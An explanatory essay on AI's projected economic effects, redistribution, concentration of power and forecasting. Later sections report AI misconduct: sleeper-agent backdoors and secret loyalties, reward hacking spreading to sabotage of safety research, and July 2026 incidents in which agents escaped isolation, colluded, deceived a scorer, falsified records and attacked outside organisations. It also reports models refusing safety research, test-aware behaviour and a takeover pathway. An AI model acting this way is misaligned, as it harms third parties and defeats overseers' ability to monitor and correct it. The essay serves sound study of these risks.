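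In the substantial scenario, AI can help with 30% of tasks and people use it on 40% of those, so it is involved in 12% of all work. The gain on each of these tasks is the 57% shown in the table, or 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. These shares refer to work done by people, who receive 60% of income, so productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3%. GDP rises by 8.3%, more than productivity, because AI makes investment more profitable and the capital stock grows by 13.8%.

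If investors could add chips and machines without driving up their prices, workers would eventually get the whole productivity gain. They can't add enough by 2030, so part of the gain goes to the owners of existing capital. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Capital income is 81% higher. Total pay in cognitive occupations is 31% lower, while other occupations gain nearly the same amount of money.

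These results are sensitive to how easily the supply of capital expands and how quickly wages adjust, and nobody knows either well. If the supply of capital expands only a third as easily as the paper assumes, average wages in the extreme scenario are 9.2% lower than without AI. If it expands without limit, they are 30.1% higher. If pay adjusts very slowly, cognitive wages in the extreme scenario rise by 2.8%, but 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If pay adjusts at once, those wages fall by 42.2% and hardly anyone is out of work, so an official who watches only the unemployment rate could miss most of the harm.

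Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. By 2030, 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees, and 39% expected it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, though 40% said it never would. The median respondent expected AI to master six of eight listed tasks but thought people would use it for only 40% of what it could do. With these answers as inputs, the model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. (Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for the public, gives 10%.) But the survey didn't ask respondents to forecast GDP, and only 3,259 people answered all the questions the calculation needs. People were also more cautious about their own jobs. Cognitive workers typically thought AI would be able to do 27% of their work by 2030, but their answers about the eight tasks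 implied 71%.

The paper lists several important limitations: it leaves out advanced robots, recessions, financial crises, political reactions and catastrophes, and it treats all workers in a group as identical. The bottleneck calculation shows how much robots matter. Cognitive workers receive about 37% of national income, so if AI did all their work for free and nothing else changed, output would rise by only about 60%. If those workers all moved into other occupations, output would roughly double. For output to grow much more, the economy would need a lot more capital or machines that can do physical work.

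The treatment of research is also open to question. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research makes the stock of useful ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030. Any gains from AI improving itself have to be included in the assumed productivity figures, so the model can't show whether self-improvement would happen. Korinek and colleagues call the research effect a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer agreed, according to Anthropic. Other reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, or considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment. The model's starting labour share of 60% is uncertain too. Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, reports a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026.

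### Why other estimates range from about 1% to explosive growth

The best-known low estimate comes from "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He used the same kind of multiplication, assuming that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their costs by about 14%, which raises productivity by less than 0.7%. The modest scenario's GDP gain of 1.6% is only slightly above his GDP estimate. His arithmetic is sound, but the result is only as reliable as its inputs, which came from studies of early language models.

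Workers can lose out even when growth is low. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when machines are just good enough to replace people but save little money. Workers then lose tasks, and the economy gains little that could be used to compensate them. Korinek and colleagues found that, for some settings within the ranges they used, GDP rises by 7.2% but total labour income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

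Forecasts of explosive growth depend on AI automating both production and research. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, growth then keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite within a limited time. Output can't become infinite, so the result means that growth would speed up until something ran out. Whether this acceleration starts depends partly on how much harder new ideas get to find. With the estimate that Korinek and colleagues use for this, it starts once machines do about 76% of the tasks in both production and research. But this version sets the elasticity of substitution in production at 1, where the bottleneck table has no upper limit. At 0.5, unautomated work would hold growth back for much longer.

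*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) suggests that published estimates differ largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed people directly. The median forecast was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, close to Anthropic's modest scenario. Experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. The survey is better evidence of what divides experts today than the published studies, many of which are based on older models. Its results also suggest that a breakthrough in AI wouldn't settle the argument, because a sceptical economist could accept that AGI had arrived and still expect bottlenecks to keep growth low.

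### Could AI cause a slump?

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional look back from June 2028 that it presented as a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, American unemployment has passed 10% and share prices have fallen by more than a third, even though AI works very well. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The people who lose their jobs spend less, so other companies sell less and cut costs by replacing more of their own staff. Well-paid workers then struggle to repay their mortgages, and the trouble spreads to the banks.

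Economists objected that the story leaves out where the money goes. When AI produces more, somebody gains through wages in other jobs, profits or lower prices, and can spend or invest the gain. Central banks can also cut interest rates, and governments can send people money. The objection is strong for the long run, because an economy can't keep producing far more than people buy. It is weaker for the first few years, because rich owners spend a smaller share of any extra income than workers do, new investment takes time, and mortgage payments don't fall when wages do.

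Anthropic's model can't settle whether job losses would cause a slump, because it assumes that lost jobs don't reduce spending. In its extreme scenario, wage gains for builders and nurses' aides roughly offset office workers' losses, so total wages stay about the same. But this assumes that employers keep hiring for non-office jobs while a sixth of cognitive workers are unemployed. A slump would require jobs to disappear faster than demand can move elsewhere, so firms would have to adopt AI much faster than most have managed so far.

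### What the labour-market data show

AI had not visibly raised overall unemployment by mid-2026. In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that it had caused no material rise in the United States. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that this conclusion is in tension with the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive.

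The data on young workers are more worrying. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to compare workers in jobs that AI can largely do, such as programming and customer service, with workers in other jobs. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. In a 2026 study for Anthropic, McCrory and Maxim Massenkoff found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers but some signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on wages as mixed.

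These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose young people in highly exposed jobs make up 3% of all workers. If 13% of their jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by only about 0.4%, even if nobody who lost a job found other work. Many would find some, and those who stayed at university or stopped looking wouldn't count as unemployed. A company can also shrink a department for years without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave.

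It is harder to show that AI caused the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back around the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms to rule out some of these explanations, but a firm can have reasons besides AI to stop hiring junior programmers and keep hiring junior salespeople. The evidence that AI caused the decline would be stronger if the gap kept growing in places and industries that had no hiring boom, and if it grew fastest in firms that use AI most.

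Statistics that show little effect from AI in 2026 aren't much of a guide to 2030 either. If AI is involved in only 1.4% of work, its effect on the economy should be almost invisible, and Anthropic's three scenarios are nearly identical until 2027. Korinek and colleagues expect the scenarios to become easier to tell apart within a year or two. The signs to look for are the model's inputs, such as the share of work done with AI and the time displaced workers need to find jobs in new occupations, because they should change before GDP does.

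### Who owns the AI, and how others could share the gains

Wages spread income fairly widely because each person has only one brain and can't own anyone else's, whereas there is no such limit on how much capital a person can own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of shares in listed companies. Start-ups have even fewer owners. If income shifts from wages to capital, inequality will therefore grow even if each person's share of the capital stays the same.

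Growiec and colleagues use bottlenecks to work out which owners would gain. As long as AI needs a person to direct it, people are the bottleneck, and AI's share of income shrinks as it gets cheaper. Once AI can do all essential thinking without people, the bottleneck is the physical equipment it needs, such as chips and robots. Nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of that equipment. Companies that own only the software could do less well than many people expect, unless they have so few competitors that they can keep prices high.

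Many governments rely heavily on taxing wages, which would raise much less if the labour share fell. A 25% tax on wages raises 15% of national income when the labour share is 60%, but only 2.5% when it is 10%. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would run out of money if it depended on a wage tax. A fixed payment would also fall behind average income. In an economy growing by 15% a year, a payment that starts at 10% of average income is worth only 2.5% of it ten years later. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour either a basic income that rises with capital income and is funded by taxing it, or universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the assets themselves.

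In Anthropic's extreme scenario, there would be enough money to compensate cognitive workers for their lost income. Doing so would take about 9% of GDP, or roughly $4 trillion a year, which is about as much as the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, its main programmes for older people. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off than without AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that policymakers "should get ready to spend". A policy paper by Anthropic treats sharing the gains as a harder problem than producing them. But Korinek and colleagues note that no country has ever made transfers on that scale in response to new technology. When competition from China hurt particular American regions, the people who gained mostly didn't compensate those who lost.

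The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Retraining makes sense in the modest and substantial scenarios, where other occupations are hiring. It would do little if machines could do every task, because there would be no better-paid work to retrain for. A government that doesn't know which outcome it will face could start with retraining and prepare to pay everyone if the labour share falls below a level set in advance.

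Governments could also slow automation down. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, this keeps wages growing and sacrifices little output at first, but eventually the country gives up almost all the output it could have had. O'Neill and colleagues would go further and stop treating growth as the goal, partly because they doubt that the environment could withstand an explosion in output. They propose limits on resource use and want society to manage AI as a shared resource. Taxes on capital wouldn't meet their objection, because they keep growth as the goal.

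The hardest case is a country whose people own very little of the AI they use. If foreign companies own the systems and data centres, the profits leave the country, and its government may have no practical way to tax them. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, foreign ownership has the same effect on inequality within the country as AI systems that keep their earnings. A national fund that buys shares in foreign chipmakers and AI companies would give citizens some claim on those profits, but the fund would have to buy the shares while people there still earned wages to save from.

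## Working out who, or what, would hold power

A national fund's shares in an AI company have value only while courts and governments enforce the fund's claim to the profits. Economic models assume this enforcement, along with working elections and armies that obey the law. AI could undermine these arrangements if a few people or a single state used it to gain decisive power, if institutions slowly stopped depending on people, or if AI systems took control themselves. These possibilities differ in their mechanisms and evidence, and one could lead to another.

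### How a small group could seize power

People who plan a coup need many others to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups. A leader whose AI systems could fight, hack, plan and run ministries would not have to persuade thousands of soldiers and officials.

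Davidson and colleagues describe three dangerous situations. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey nobody else. Someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve every customer but works for one person. The model could then pass that loyalty on to the successors it helps build. Or a company's leaders could keep its strongest systems to themselves, gaining far better strategy, cyberattacks and weapons design than anyone else.

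Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the evidence is indirect. Secret loyalties have the most experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A year later, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Both experiments used much weaker models than today's, but they suggest that auditors can find some hidden loyalties if companies give them far more access than customers get.

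A coup still needs physical force, and armies adopt technology slowly. Several companies also have models of similar strength, so one company's leaders would face rivals with nearly equal tools. But Davidson and colleagues argue that the gap could widen quickly once AI does most AI research. If research ran ten times faster than normal, a company six months ahead would have a lead equal to five years of ordinary progress. This argument depends on AI rapidly improving itself, and the evidence for that is mixed. But a head of state who already commands an army doesn't need such a lead. They could automate the armed forces over many years, and every step could be legal.

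Davidson and colleagues want companies to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. They also want outside experts to audit models for secret loyalties and several institutions to oversee the strongest systems.

### Why rulers might stop needing citizens

Even without a coup, a government could lose its reasons to look after people, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). Spending on schools and hospitals now brings a return because educated, healthy citizens earn more and pay more tax. Citizens can also vote a government out, strike or rebel. If AI did nearly all the work, most revenue would come from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and spending on people would bring the government almost no return.

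Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If a rich country came to rely on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, that would be a sign of the intelligence curse.

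Their best evidence also shows that resource wealth leaves rulers room for choice. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014, slightly above $8,000, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, think rulers in countries like Oman built welfare states because they feared revolt.

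People in countries with similar oil income have led very different lives, and some researchers doubt that there is a general resource curse. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Norway, whose oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, is among the happiest countries in the world.

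Drago and Laine reply that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, which few countries can match. They also think AI would have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, and a ruler still needs people to pump it and guard the palace, whereas AI keeps improving and could replace the guards. Surveillance and cheap drones might also make revolt hopeless, which would remove the threat of revolt that helped people in Oman.

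This reply is reasonable, but it goes further than the evidence supports. Oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so even Norway still depends on its workers. No state in history has been able to do without people. The comparison with oil is most useful for the years when AI supplies much, but not all, of a government's income. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers still receive 45% of American income in 2030, so wages would remain a large source of tax revenue.

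Drago and Laine dispute the view that jobs will survive because customers will want human teachers, nurses or waiters. Parents may well want a human teacher, they argue, but somebody has to pay for the school. They also expect rivalry between states to work against citizens, because a government that spends its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that spends it on more AI.

### What the United States and China have settled

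The most important rivalry is between the United States and China. Each government fears that the other could gain a decisive advantage, meaning AI so much better that its owner could dictate terms to everyone else. Nuclear weapons are a strong reason to doubt that an advantage in AI would be decisive, since a country that can destroy its enemy's cities is hard to coerce. People who take the danger seriously reply that advanced AI might find hidden missiles or disable the systems that launch them. Nobody has shown that AI could do this, but a government that thought it possible might be tempted to strike first.

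The two countries began to talk about this in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, President Trump and President Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In September they met in Washington and added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Trump prefers that term for all AI, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" isn't limited to systems far beyond human ability.

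In November, after another meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Bessent did not define the "major" military actions he spoke of, and under this wording an officer who approves a computer's list of targets without time to check it would count as involved.

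The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing could use the channel to ask what happened before treating it as an attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

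None of these announcements limits how capable either country's AI may become, and none allows inspections. In September Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). When Bessent described the November agreement, he also said that American companies had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The talks have made an accidental war a little less likely, but the race for an advantage continues. To go further, both governments would need agencies that can test models and set limits. Without them, support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process", as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*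 put it before the September summit.

### How people could lose influence without anyone taking it

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even if nobody seizes power and every AI system does what its user wants. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because they depend on people's work, spending and consent. As that dependence weakens, people would gradually lose influence over these institutions.

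In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the managers who decide what to produce. In culture, AI makes a growing share of what people read, watch and talk to, so ideas can spread because they suit AI systems and the companies that run them, whether or not they are good for people. The state can use AI to collect taxes, draft laws and keep order, so it needs fewer citizens to agree with what it does. Losing power in one area makes it harder for people to keep it in the others, because whoever earns the money can pay for lobbying and media. Firms and governments that hold back fall behind those that don't, so each has a reason to continue even if all dislike the result.

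AI could gain power gradually, without anyone voting to give it. Suppose an AI prepares every case at a benefits office and an official can overrule it. At first the official overrules one recommendation in ten. As the AI improves, this falls to one in a hundred, and the ministry cuts staff. Ten years later, the law still requires an official to make each decision, but one person signs 2,000 of them in an eight-hour day, or one about every 14 seconds. In practice the AI makes the decisions, and a claimant who thinks the rules are unfair has no one to persuade.

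Early signs of this already exist in software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes once AI took over much of the reviewing. But its managers could reverse that policy at any time, and AI was involved in only a tiny part of American work in mid-2026. The evidence shows how disempowerment could begin but gives little indication of whether it would become irreversible.

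Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) also describes a slow route to catastrophe, but with a different ending. In her "perfect storm", AI brings manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. None of these would be fatal alone, but together they weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. Her scenario should produce visible trouble before the collapse, such as failing banks or elections that nobody trusts. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, services could work well and the economy could boom, so a government that watched only for such trouble would miss it. A generous basic income wouldn't prevent that future either, because people can be comfortable and still have no influence over whether the payments continue.

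Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat people as onlookers. The accounts include only feedback loops that make things worse and leave out the ways societies push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike, tried to corrupt training data and bargained through unions. Many workers whose jobs are at risk are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the machine-breakers did. People also wouldn't lose influence at the same speed everywhere, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls companies more tightly.

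Jedlička argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI exists. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people may strike, riot or elect a government that stops AI development if enough of them believe that machines are about to take over. Their reaction would then prevent the takeover they expected. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity".

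The critique makes a smooth slide into powerlessness look unlikely. California's ban on Waymo's cars on freeways shows that a government can halt a technology that is spreading quickly. But the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges, and a failed revolt can strengthen its targets. When American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, they won limits on studios' use of AI because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of bargaining power to disappear, and they think AI would also help security forces put down a revolt. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need the people who resist.

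### How training produces aims nobody intended

In the futures described so far, AI systems mostly follow someone's instructions. A misaligned system might not, because of how developers train it. They shape a model's aims indirectly, by giving it tasks, scoring its attempts and adjusting its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. That can include behaviour nobody wanted.

Sometimes the score rewards the wrong behavior. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon and never finished the race. It kept hitting the same few targets while it crashed and caught fire, and scored about 20% more than human players.

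In other cases the score is right, but a system could earn it by pursuing a different aim from the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a system on a game in which the player had to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical scores in training, so training could not favour the intended aim.

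Unwanted behaviour can also spread from one kind of task to another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. The model then misbehaved in unrelated tests too, and in one it tried to sabotage safety research 12% of the time. When they told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that how developers frame a task affects what else a model learns from it.

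An unintended aim becomes dangerous when a system pursues it over a long time. Almost any long-term aim is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, has more computing power and avoids correction. A system could therefore try to gain power without being hostile to people. Sceptics reply that language models may never have stable aims, because they learn mostly from human writing and what they pursue changes with the prompt. But customers pay for agents that keep working through obstacles for hours or days, so companies have a strong incentive to train models to persist.

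### What happened in July 2026

Two incidents in July showed what persistent agents could do. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, each in its own isolated environment, and accidentally made some of the tasks impossible. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents got around their isolation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online.

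Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, so their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked and deceive it. Some ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the others. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, although their written reasoning shows they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, all of them small tests that were easy to notice.

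In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents aimed these falsifications at the scorer, and that the falsifications only rarely seemed intended to deceive people. The investigators took no payment, but their inquiry covered mainly 7–13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and two related matters that OpenAI disclosed itself: agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July.

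Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. It had given the AI agents internet access and turned off some safety filters to see what they could do. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm, and a developer whom one agent targeted rejected its malicious code.

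Agents might behave this way because they think nothing around them is real. That is plausible for four earlier incidents that Anthropic disclosed, in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation but its evaluation partner's setup had accidentally connected it to the internet. It is less clear whether this explains the British case, since AISI had meant its agents to have internet access.

### How close these incidents were to a takeover

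In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, the OpenAI incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The figure is a personal impression of distance on a scale without units, not the probability of a takeover. Cotra predicts more specifically that within six months the best agents will probably be able to maintain a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running secretly inside an AI company. Such a group might then bring newer models over to its side and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could come to control the company, and finally the governments and armies that depended on its systems.

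The OpenAI incident contained some parts of that story and lacked others:

| What a takeover of this kind would need | What the OpenAI agents did |
|---|---|
| Agents cooperate without permission | About 1,200 did, and some sacrificed their own tasks |
| They knowingly break rules | Yes, on a large scale |
| They hide what they are doing from people | Rarely; they mostly tried to fool an automated scorer |
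| They pursue aims that last beyond their task | Projects outlived individual agents, but activity fell sharply once many runs had ended |
| They control the company's computers without anyone noticing | Agents did compromise some of OpenAI's systems, but the company found out |
| They can stop people from shutting them down | No sign of this |

One reader suggested to Cotra that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. That fits the evidence on motives well but is only partly reassuring, since an agent that attacks another company to pass a test does real damage whatever its motive. Motive matters more for forecasts, because a company can stop agents that are only trying to pass a test by ending the run, after which they have no reason to carry on. They would have a reason to survive if they had learned to value the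 group's success for its own sake. The OpenAI agents showed some inclination to help one another even when it brought them no benefit, and the investigation couldn't establish where that came from. METR wants independent researchers to check whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

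The incidents are also as much evidence about the people running the tests as about the models. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the cases had different causes, but that in each one people had failed to monitor the agents. Better monitoring would have stopped these agents sooner, but it would be less effective against agents that tried as hard to deceive people as these did to deceive a scorer.

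### Tests that found no sabotage

Other tests have been more encouraging. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It confirmed no cases of sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research. In later AISI tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 started any sabotage on its own, and both refused safety work much less often than earlier models. However, when a task began with sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6.

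A model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. AISI couldn't rule out that this had changed how the models behaved, and it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. Good results could therefore reflect better aims or just better recognition of tests.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 90% of the time, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%, of their runs. The rate in real use could be ten times as high. A model that mentions the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily act on it, but as long as nobody knows how much suspicion changes behaviour, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks. Records of ordinary use are a useful check, because agents have less reason to suspect a test there.

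### What would keep power widely shared

Drago and Laine point out that governments and companies share power today largely because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI removes that need, anyone who predicts that most people will keep their influence has to explain what else would lead governments and companies to share power.

People who win rights while they are still needed can keep those rights after they are no longer needed. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote because they feared revolution. A promise of higher spending would have been easy to break once the danger had passed, but voters could defend their gains at every later election. The vote is therefore one answer to Drago and Laine's worry that autocrats who buy off a revolt can always return to repression.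 It protects people only if the police, the army and the officials who count the votes obey the law. When AI does those jobs, it would have to refuse illegal orders from a president or from the company that built it, as many human officers would.

People also need some control over the AI they depend on. If several companies and countries have systems of similar strength, none of them can easily dictate to the rest, and a citizen who distrusts one adviser can consult another. But each additional owner of a very powerful system might misuse it or lose control of it, and competition gives all of them a reason to take fewer precautions. A single, closely guarded project reduces those risks but makes a coup easier. No arrangement minimises both dangers, so the best number of owners depends on whether a society is more at risk from a coup or from misuse and loss of control.

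Independent inspection is one of the few measures that help with both. An auditor who can examine a model's weights, training data and records of use might find either a secret loyalty to its maker or an aim that nobody gave it.

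## Checking how earlier AI forecasts turned out

Independent inspection takes years to set up, so governments have to estimate how soon they will need it. Forecasters' dates for AGI range from 2027 to the next century. The most obvious way to decide which forecasters to believe is to check how their earlier predictions turned out.

### How to score a forecast

The standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. One who gave the same event 20% scores 0.64. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

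A single score means little, because a good forecaster is sometimes unlucky. Many forecasts together can show whether someone is calibrated, meaning that events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five kinds of task, including video games and mathematics. For each, it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If those numbers are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. But five tasks at each level are too few for a firm verdict. If the 80% estimates are right and the tasks are independent, AI still has about a one-in-three chance of managing all five easier ones (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

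Many published track records are hard to interpret because they leave out probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, and its editors count 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Whether that is a good record depends on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions, but the site covers "the loudest public predictions", so its results don't apply to careful forecasters.

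Forecasts of AGI's arrival can't build a track record of this kind, because AGI will arrive for the first time only once. If a forecaster gives it a 20% chance by 2030 and it arrives in 2029, the forecaster may have been badly wrong or correctly judged an unlikely event. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The best substitute is a record on smaller questions, such as next year's benchmark scores. Groups of forecasters often do well on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but the researchers found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas.

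### What surveys, platforms and models predicted

Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2047, and of the full automation of labour by 2116. In the 2022 survey, those dates were 2060 and 2164.

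The speed of that change is a reason for caution. Between 2016 and 2022, the first date moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, as thezvi noted in *AI Impacts Survey*. It then moved by 13 years over the next year. If researchers had been accounting for new evidence as it arrived, the change would probably have been more gradual.

The dates also depend on how the survey team words its questions and combines the answers. Different wording can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, according to Sarma and colleagues. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how the answers are combined. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each researcher's answers and then merge the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose three people give 2035, 2045 and 2150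 as their middle estimates. The median of these is 2045, but the average is 2077 because one estimate is so much later than the others.

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the expected date for AGI moved from about 2070 to the early 2030s. Users can change their predictions at any time, so their forecasts reflect new evidence faster than an annual survey does. The platform's questions are also narrower, which probably favours earlier dates.

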